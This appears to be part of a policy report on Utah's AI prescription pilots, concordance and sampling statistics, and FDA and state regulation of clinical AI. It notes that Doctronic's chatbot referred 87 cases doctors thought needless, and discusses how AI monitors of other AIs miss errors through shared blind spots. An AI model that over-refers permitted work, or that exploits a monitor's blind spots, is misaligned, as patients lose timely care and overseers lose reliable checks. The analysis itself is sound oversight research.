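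Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

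The chatbot can renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case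 to a doctor.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

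Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal needs a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave KSL, a Utah broadcaster, the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

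The state refused the next day. The heads of the two agencies wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Their main argument is sound for the first phase, when a doctor's approval of every renewal protects patients. It doesn't answer the board's concern about the later phases, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the AI can work without that approval.

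The state changed the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, which could reveal an ulcer that a patient forgot to mention. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, lists better requirements for records and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

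The requirement for leaving the first phase has also changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the first 250 under the old rule would have included only about five of them, and Doctronic could have started renewing blood thinners on its own based mainly on its record with other drugs.

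### The first five months

The published results cover the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give them as percentages, converted here to counts per 1,000 requests. The AI recommended renewal for 720 requests and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 655 of the 720 recommendations (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and thought that about 43 could go ahead. In total, one of the two doctors accepted about 698 of the 720 recommendations (97%).

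The 97% makes the system look better than it is, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the two doctors are equally strict, the second would have questioned about 43 of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. Both doctors would then accept only 612 of the 720, or 85%.

On the same assumption, the two doctors would agree about 88% of the time, close to the 91% agreement between the first doctor and the AI. This fits the State of Utah slides, which report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The result is respectable for a routine task and suggests that some of the disagreement with the AI comes from differences between doctors.

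The doctors work for Doctronic, however, and the number of cases was small. The state has started an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot missed a patient's ulcer, the reviewer would see a clean history and agree with the renewal, and that agreement would count in the AI's favour.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

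The AI also erred on the side of caution. Doctors thought 87 of the 280 requests it passed to them hadn't needed their review. The state welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests.

A tuned system would need a new test. Suppose it approves 800 requests instead of 720. If the extra 80 all come from the 87 unnecessary referrals, doctors would agree with about 92% of its approvals. If it picks the 80 at random from all the requests it used to refer, they would agree with only 85%. The results so far can't show which would happen. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford, who is on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, warned in a journal commentary about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption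 without the scrutiny the original received.

About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, so all the published evidence comes from a system that needed a doctor's approval to prescribe. Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots. In one, Legion Health renews psychiatric maintenance drugs that are not controlled substances, such as common antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. On 5 October 2026, the state announced three others. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises their agreements. August AI will renew long-term drugs for stable adults, after checking the prescription database and screening for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Expect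 Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor exercises. Neither of these two pilots had started by 8 October.

The third company, Nolla Health, goes further with an app that issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. HealthDay (2026) reports that no other state has let an AI prescribe without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight topical drugs, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. The app's price would be hard to sustain if doctors had to read every prescription indefinitely.

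Nolla follows the same sequence as Doctronic, but with fewer patients and stricter checks at the start.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | 250 patients at first; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 100 patients, with two doctors approving each prescription |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
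| Review of a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Accounts of Nolla's second stage differ. HealthDay reports 400 patients and, like the state, describes the review as weekly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports 500 patients and daily review. The difference matters little for statistics, but it matters a lot to a patient with a bad prescription, which a doctor might see the next day or not until the next week.

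Nolla can advance only if it agrees with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and misses no hard stops, such as the patient being under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or having severe acne. The licensing board has more influence this time, since Nolla met its members before the launch and a doctor the board chose oversees the prescription reviews.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients come to no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients (0.97¹⁰⁰). So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3%. With 500 patients and no serious harm, the limit falls to 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with none seriously harmed.

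Outcomes for the first 100 patients also can't show how the AI would have performed alone, because two doctors must approve each prescription. The state learns more from the prescriptions that the doctors stop. If they stop three dangerous ones, the AI has failed even though no patient was harmed.

A limit of 3% is tolerable for acne creams, though it would be alarming for a blood thinner. Doctors have prescribed these creams for decades and know that the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Most of the evidence that Nolla's patients are safe comes from this experience, and very little will come from the first 100 patients. A company that moved from creams to pills and kept the same stages and numbers would have much weaker evidence of safety.

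An AI can also pass the concordance requirement by luck when there are few cases. If doctors would agree with Nolla's AI 93% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions, and about a 4% chance on 500. The state mentions "hundreds of cases" in its description of the test, which is a much better basis for a decision than the first 100.

How well the hard-stop requirement tests the system depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If the system misses one hard stop in ten, and five of the first 100 patients should trigger one, it has a 59% chance of missing none. Investigators could test this more efficiently by inventing 300 patients who should each trigger a hard stop. If the system stopped for all of them, the investigators could be fairly confident that it misses no more than 1% of such cases. Under Nolla's agreement, outside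 auditors will stress-test the system's safeguards, which could include a similar test.

### What a 10% sample can find

In the last stage, doctors never see most prescriptions. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 0.2% of all its prescriptions are dangerous. A 10% sample contains 100 prescriptions, so the chance that it includes a dangerous one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With a 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement permits, the chance is under 10%.

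The doctor also has to recognise the danger when she sees it. If she catches 40% of errors, as in the earlier example of prior review, she has only about an 8% chance of discovering the danger from a month's 10% sample.

Sampling is more likely to find a dangerous prescription over a longer period. After a year, doctors would have read 1,200 of 12,000 prescriptions, with a 91% chance that at least one of those they read was dangerous. But by then the AI would have issued about 24 dangerous prescriptions, about 22 of them unseen by any doctor. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system has a problem, which may help later patients, but it can't replace a check that protects each patient.

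Reviewers can find more errors by choosing which cases to read. Suppose half of the dangerous prescriptions go to the 10% of patients who are oldest or take the most drugs. If doctors read 100 prescriptions from this group instead of 100 chosen at random, their chance of seeing a dangerous one rises from 18% to about 63%. However, an opaque system may make its worst mistakes in patients who seem ordinary, so doctors should keep part of the sample random.

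Under Nolla's agreement, doctors must also review every reported adverse event and every clinical disagreement, so some of the review is targeted. Disagreements will be rarer in the last stage, though, simply because fewer doctors will be looking at cases.

Utah is also considering longer-term models of oversight. One model in the State of Utah slides resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing authority would then supervise the system as it does doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for common standards before AI systems practise medicine.

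The comparison with a trainee doctor is useful because hospitals reduce supervision as trainees show what they can do. But a doctor remains the same person after training, while a company can replace its system overnight. A new error would then affect every patient with the same unusual feature until someone noticed. After a significant update, a system should therefore return to an earlier stage of supervision, at least for the kinds of patient whose treatment the update changes.

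### Agreement with doctors is the wrong measure of a better treatment

Concordance suits prescription renewals fairly well because the AI has only two choices, doctors make the same decision many times a day, and most disagreements are about missing information. It also suits Nolla's system, which, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, can select only from treatment pathways that people have approved in advance.

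Even then, a concordance figure means little without a comparison. Doctronic's 91% counts only the renewals that the AI recommended. If we also count its referrals, doctors agreed with 848 of the AI's 1,000 decisions, or 85%. A program that renewed every prescription would have scored about 74%, since the doctors would have renewed 742. The AI clearly did better than that, but by less than the 91% suggests.

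Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. But a program can reach a high agreement rate without assessing patients individually. If doctors gave the same cream to 90% of patients with mild acne, a program that prescribed it to everyone would agree with them in 90% of cases.

Concordance also counts all disagreements equally, whether they are about the strength of a cream or about a pregnant patient. Utah has tried to address this by rating the risk of each disagreement and setting a separate requirement for hard stops. The American College of Physicians still objected, writing to the licensing board's chair in June 2026 that concordance alone does not establish that the tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations.

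Concordance doesn't work as a measure when an AI chooses better treatments than doctors do. Suppose a system chooses the same treatment as doctors for 90% of patients and a better one for the other 10%. Its concordance is 90%, so it would fail Nolla's test. A system that copied doctors' choices, including their mistakes, would score 100% and pass. If a company trains its system on the reviewers' corrections, concordance will rise even if the corrections are wrong.

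A panel of experts could judge the disagreements without knowing which choice was the AI's. Doctronic's own scientists did something like this with 500 telehealth visits. The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of the visits, and expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of those where they differed. The study hasn't been independently reviewed and doesn't cover renewals, but it illustrates that a disagreement isn't always the AI's mistake. But a panel can recognise a treatment as better only if experts already have some reason to think it is, so researchers still need a trial when the AI chooses a treatment for reasons nobody understands.

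### Supervision by a second AI

Another AI could review every decision at little cost. Doctronic's agreement already provides for an LLM to judge all patient interactions, and for other software to check for dangerous interactions, medication errors and signs that a patient is deteriorating.

A more ambitious version is part of ADVOCATE, the US government programme that is paying for Atman Health's rule-based heart failure system. ADVOCATE supports several AI agents that would manage patients with heart disease, and a separate system from Stanford that would supervise such agents. Stanford's design combines an outlier filter, a set of rules and an auditing agent.

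Each part suits a different kind of error. An outlier filter compares a decision with past decisions for similar patients, so it can flag a dose five times higher than usual even if no one wrote a rule about it. A rule, like the potassium limit in the earlier heart failure example, can block a known danger. An auditing agent can read the whole conversation and notice, for example, that the patient mentioned dizziness and the first AI never followed up.

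Suppose a clinical AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and the supervisor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A doctor would then have to read 650 flagged cases instead of 10,000. About a quarter of the flagged cases would contain an error, compared with one in 50 of all cases, so she would find it much easier to stay alert. The supervisor would still miss 40 errors, which would reach patients.

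This calculation assumes that the supervisor is as good at finding the first AI's errors as any others. Suppose instead that the two systems share half of their blind spots, and the supervisor misses all 100 errors that result. It would still catch 80 of the other 100, but 120 errors would reach patients instead of 40. Developers might miss this problem if they test the supervisor with errors they planted themselves, because people tend to plant errors they can recognise.

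The supervisor and the first AI probably share some blind spots. LLMs learn from much of the same text, so both may have learned the same outdated advice. They also usually receive the same facts, so if a patient didn't mention her ulcer, neither can take it into account. And if the supervisor is given the first AI's explanation, a persuasive one may lead it to approve a wrong decision.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a second company's model to check the first therefore helps less than it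 would if their errors were independent.

Experiments in medicine suggest that AI checkers can still be worth having. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. An LLM checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the LLM made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is encouraging because the patients were real. But OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. The LLM was also checking people, and two LLMs probably share more mistakes than a person and an LLM do.

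In *First, Do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models that checked other models' advice on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. A group of different models gave less harmful advice than single models did, by about 8 percentage points on the study's safety measure. No patient received the advice.

The earlier experiments with traffic-light ratings from other LLMs and with repeated runs of one model support the same conclusion. But errors that persist across repeated runs are also the ones a similar model is most likely to share.

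A supervisor will be more useful if it has information that the first AI lacks, such as laboratory results or pharmacy records. It should also form its own view before it reads the first AI's reasons. Rules such as the potassium limit in Stanford's design also help, because they don't depend on what either model learned from text.

None of these checks solves the problem of treatments that are better for reasons nobody knows. An outlier filter would flag such a treatment as unusual, and an auditing agent trained on existing medical writing would probably flag it too. The case would then go to a doctor, who couldn't judge it either. An autonomous system should block such treatments by default, but researchers could collect the blocked proposals and test the most promising ones.

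### Limits that need no explanation

Engineers can prevent some harm without knowing why an AI makes its choices, for example by setting zones a surgical robot can't enter. For drugs, the simplest limit is a list of what the system may prescribe. Utah's lists range from about 20 to about 200 drugs. The Nolla app may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes severe birth defects, even if it badly misjudges a patient's face.

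The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The acne list follows this principle closely, but Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs follows it less well. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs but included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and glipizide, a diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar too far. A drug list also doesn't identify which patients should take the drugs, and apixaban is dangerous for some people even though it is a good choice for others.

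Dose limits reduce the harm from a wrong choice. In the renewal pilots, the AI can't change the dose at all. It can supply at most 90 days of medication at a time, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. A system that adjusts doses needs looser limits. Suppose an insulin program may change the dose by no more than 10% a day. One wrong increase takes a patient from 20 units to 22, which is unlikely to be disastrous, but seven such increases in a row would take her to 39. The program therefore needs a maximum dose as well as a maximum daily change.

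These limits can also cause harm. A patient who suddenly needs much more insulin will be undertreated if the dose can rise only 10% a day, and a patient who runs out of a heart drug may go without it while her case waits for a doctor. A hard stop protects patients only if a doctor is available soon after. Nolla's patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any hour, which partly solves the problem of delay.

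Hard stops also depend on accurate information. Nolla's system will stop for a woman who says she is pregnant, but not for one who doesn't yet know she is. A doctor could make the same mistake, so this isn't a reason to prefer doctors. But testing on invented patients won't show how often it happens.

The remaining safeguard is to track what happens to patients. Only this could show that a treatment was better than any a doctor would have chosen, and it can also reveal harm from an error that the AI, its supervisor and the reviewing doctors all missed. It requires someone to collect the outcomes. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report harm of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds after a renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. If 1,000 patients each have a 0.2% chance of serious harm and the company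 hears about one case in ten, there is an 82% chance that it will have nothing to report.

A better system would contact every patient after a fixed time and check pharmacy and hospital records. It would also compare these patients with similar ones who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor's office, since some of those patients are harmed too, and others miss doses because they can't get an appointment. Doctronic's benchmarks include agreement rates, speed and patient satisfaction, but no such comparison. The state says it will measure benefits in later phases, once it has better evidence of safety.

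Nolla's patients would be easier to track, because the app could photograph them again after two or three months. Acne often improves without treatment, so better skin wouldn't prove that the AI had chosen well. But if patients with one skin type kept getting worse, the company could notice this without understanding how the app had picked their cream.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. In the pilots that diagnose and treat, including Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. The AI then immediately stops prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. The rule is sensible, but it requires spare doctors. A company that has been reviewing 10% of its prescriptions will need to review ten times as many, and if it can't find enough doctors, its patients will have to wait for their prescriptions.

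## What do regulators require when a clinical decision cannot be explained?

Utah waived its own rules to let an AI renew prescriptions, but a state can't waive federal law. If medical software is legally a device, its maker also has to satisfy the FDA. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation, which is about as close as American rules come to requiring that medical AI be explainable.

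### The American exemption for advice that doctors can check

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads its four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
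2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

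The first criterion excludes many systems whether or not doctors can follow their reasoning. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it counts the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly heart rates and oxygen levels taken from a patient's record are also a pattern. The AI Clinician, which followed sepsis patients in four-hour blocks, would therefore probably be a device even if its policy were simple enough for doctors to follow.

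To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. A doctor should be able to see what data the maker used and how well the software performed, so she can judge whether it suits her patients. Each recommendation should also come with the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or the method is a trade secret.

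Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in the information the doctor gets. In the first, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The FDA doesn't consider it a device because the doctor receives the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match her patient. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but the FDA considers it a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

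In a third example, which is closer to an opaque model, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The maker could supply all of this without changing the algorithm, by listing the inputs, describing the data, and adding a feature attribution that names the key variables. The doctor would then have most of what the FDA found missing, though she still couldn't follow how the model combined the variables. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, which can show whether doctors understand the information on the screen, but it doesn't recommend testing whether the named variables determined the output. An opaque model with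 a plausible post hoc explanation might therefore qualify, even if the explanation doesn't match how the model produced its output.

The criterion also depends on the maker's intent. If a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading its basis, the software does not become a device, although Congress wanted to avoid this behaviour.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

The FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, because the FDA reads the third criterion as covering options for a doctor to consider. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device,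 so the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law.

The examples seem broader than the rule. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan, possibly including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. In both cases, doctors often have several reasonable choices. A maker will probably find it easier to argue that its software resembles one of these examples than to prove that no other treatment is reasonable.

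The FDA did not relax its position on urgent decisions. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the agency notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The new leniency can therefore apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. Software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours still counts as a device, as do alarms for sepsis or stroke.

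The FDA also wants accepted sources, such as guidelines or published studies, to support the relevance of the information the software uses. For example, the heart disease software would lose the leniency if it used genetic variants with no established relevance to its prediction.

This is a serious obstacle for any AI that finds something new. In the earlier pneumonia example, the maker could disclose exactly how much the patient's platelet count contributed to the steroid recommendation, but no accepted source would support its relevance. The AI would probably need device review until a trial or other research established the link.

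Finally, the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device, even if it explains its recommendations well. The FDA has separate policies for some low-risk patient software and may choose not to enforce the device rules for it.

### What happens to software that fails

Opaque software that fails the fourth criterion can still be legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker must meet the requirements for that kind of device. For the riskiest devices, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before selling them. Many moderate-risk devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which a maker can often show without a clinical trial. Software that chooses drugs in a new way might have no such predecessor and would then need a fuller review. None of these routes requires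 that anyone can follow each decision.

Under the law, therefore, either the doctor can check the basis of a doubtful recommendation or the FDA reviews the software that produced it. This is reasonable in principle, but it sorts software by how easy it is to check rather than by how often it is right. If a readable tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and doctors who review its reasons correct half of the errors, 5% of the decisions are still wrong, ignoring any errors the doctors introduce. An opaque tool with a 2% error rate would do better without any correction, yet only the opaque tool would need the FDA's permission.

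Regulating the two tools differently still makes some sense, because nobody knows that the opaque tool's error rate is 2% until someone tests it. The weakness is that the readable tool may reach patients without an independent test. The government can bring exempt software back under device law if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first give notice and take comments.

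### Three recommendations under the test

Suppose a program suggests an antibiotic for a patient with a urinary infection. It uses her symptoms and past prescriptions, cites the current guideline, shows which of the guideline's requirements she meets, and warns that her record has no recent kidney test. It meets the first, second and fourth criteria, but it names only one drug, so it depends on the FDA's leniency under the third. It would be a device if it also analysed a raw signal from a laboratory instrument to identify the bacteria, and probably if it were meant for patients in septic shock, who need an antibiotic immediately.

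Suppose a neural network proposes an unfamiliar drug combination for a cancer patient and gives no reasons. Even if every input comes from the patient's ordinary medical record, the network is a medical device because the doctor can't review the basis for its choice. Its maker must satisfy the FDA before selling it for this purpose, but the doctor can still prescribe the drugs if they are already on the market.

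The doctor might also get the same proposal from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, and the company might not market the chatbot for treating patients. The doctor would then get an opaque recommendation from software the FDA had not reviewed.

Federal law would generally treat a chatbot that prescribes directly to patients as a device, because its users aren't professionals and no doctor reviews the basis for each prescription. States also reserve prescribing for people with a licence, so the chatbot would need a state's permission to prescribe there as well as any FDA clearance that device law requires.

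### The FDA's plans for generative AI

MedTech Dive reported that no device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's August discussion paper proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and includes a framework for rating their risk. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the framework has two axes. The first is what the software does, with levels running from output that doesn't direct anyone to act, through output that does and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

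Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways to confirm that a device works in practice. Makers could test it on old patient records, run it in shadow mode, try it with standardised patients or, where the risk justifies it, conduct a randomised trial. They could do all of these with a model whose decisions nobody can follow.

The most important question for chatbots is which functions of generative AI are devices, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't answer it. The discussion paper also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

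Many companies will build their devices on another company's model, which its developer can change at any time. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. Model developers could give the agency confidential information about their models, but this would be voluntary.

Binding rules may be years away. According to Covington, the FDA published a similar discussion paper about AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only years later. The agency's own page on the new paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that it doesn't change policy or settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Patients, providers and companies responded with hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

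Lenz is sceptical about the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring. She writes that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

### Between federal devices and state medicine

In the United States, the states license doctors, decide what they may do and discipline them, while the FDA approves drugs and regulates devices. This division works well enough when a doctor uses a device, but an AI that prescribes by itself is both the device and the prescriber. Some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

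*FDA and CMS seek to avoid regulatory gridlock over medical AI*, a UA.News summary of a STAT report, describes federal officials' behind-the-scenes efforts to prevent a conflict with the states over AI that performs clinical tasks such as prescribing. CMS, which runs Medicare, is involved because it decides what the programme pays for.

Federal law requires certain drugs to be prescribed by a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, which leaves the choice of prescribers largely to the states. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI qualify as such a practitioner if a state law authorises the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

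H.R. 238 doesn't require an explanation or a doctor's approval of each prescription. Its main safeguard is FDA authorisation, which may offer less protection than it seems to, because the bill accepts clearance based on similarity to an older device, or emergency authorisation, which requires only that a product may be effective. The bill also lets states decide who supervises the AI and what happens after an update. Supporters can reply that states also oversee human prescribers, and that requiring both federal and state approval is stricter than requiring either alone.

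Some states have instead restricted AI in mental health care. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars therapists from letting an AI make independent therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. An AI may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional has to review and approve it. Nevada also restricts AI in this field and bars companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care.

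Since September 2025, Texas has allowed doctors to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates. In California, an insurer may use AI to review a request for coverage, but only a licensed clinician may deny it because the care is medically unnecessary.

All of these laws put a licensed person in charge of certain decisions, but none of them requires that person to be able to trace how the AI reached its recommendation. A psychiatrist in Illinois could approve an AI's plan after assessing it carefully or after glancing at it for ten seconds. Her approval would protect patients least if the AI had relied on a pattern she didn't know about.

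### Licensing an AI instead of a person

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would create a state board to license companies that provide clinical AI and set how much each system may do without supervision. At the highest level of autonomy, an AI could diagnose and prescribe with no human supervising each case, even for critical conditions. Companies would have to carry insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, tell patients that an AI is treating them, and preserve their right to human review.

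The bill relies on performance data instead of explanations. New services could operate for two years under a provisional licence, during which they would have to meet human safety benchmarks. The Institute argues that shortages of doctors already harm patients, and that people will use unregulated AI if states don't provide a legal route. The second point is fair, since a patient who can't get an appointment can already ask a chatbot.

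But the bill's procedures favour approval. The board would have to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application. It would have 11 voting members, only one of whom would have to be a licensed physician, and the governor could remove any of them at any time. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, so if all 11 members voted, four could block a safety rule that the other seven supported.

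The bill would exempt from licensing systems that only suggest a diagnosis or treatment for chronic and non-critical conditions, including those that advise patients directly. An opaque app could therefore recommend a specific drug to a patient with diabetes without a licence, as long as it didn't prescribe the drug. Under the FDA's guidance, the same app would be a medical device.

The drafters try to limit this conflict by describing AI care as a professional service, and they say the same of tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. They have some legal support, because in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate such tests as devices and treated them as services. But professionals carry out a laboratory test for a particular patient, while a company can give the same software to a million people, which makes the software look much more like a product.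 A state can't change federal law by calling that software a service.

In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. Wachter and Emanuel both support licensing even though they disagree about whether doctors will improve on AI in the long run. An opinion article published in STAT that month, and excerpted by Penn LDI (2026), similarly argues that the FDA's process was built for static products such as imaging algorithms and is unfit for autonomous AI that keeps changing. It reports more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states.

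A licence for medical AI might not require traceable decisions, since medical boards license surgeons without being able to trace how their brains arrive at a judgement. Boards rely on exams, supervised training and a record of conduct, and they can restrict or withdraw a licence. A licence for AI could similarly cover acne but not heart failure, and regulators could expand it as evidence accumulates.

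One objection is that a board learns less from an exam about an AI than about a person. A doctor who can answer hard questions about heart failure will almost certainly notice that the patient in front of her is unconscious. Nobody can assume such basic competence in software that passes the same exam, so the AI would need much broader testing. A board can also question a doctor about her reasons after a bad outcome, but the reasons an AI gives may not reflect how it reached its decision.

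A doctor who could lose her licence and her career has a reason to be careful with every patient. The threat of losing a licence can influence the company that runs an AI, but not the AI itself. However, withdrawing one licence would stop every copy of a dangerous system at once. It would also leave every patient who depended on the system without care, so regulators might hesitate.

Requiring fifty separate licences could also delay safety fixes. If a company had to wait for each state to approve an update that corrects a dangerous dose, patients in the slowest state would keep getting the old dose after patients elsewhere were getting the corrected one. A national licence would avoid this but would need federal legislation, because states now control medical licensing. A state licence wouldn't replace the FDA's review unless Congress changed device law.

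### Europe's rules on transparency and oversight

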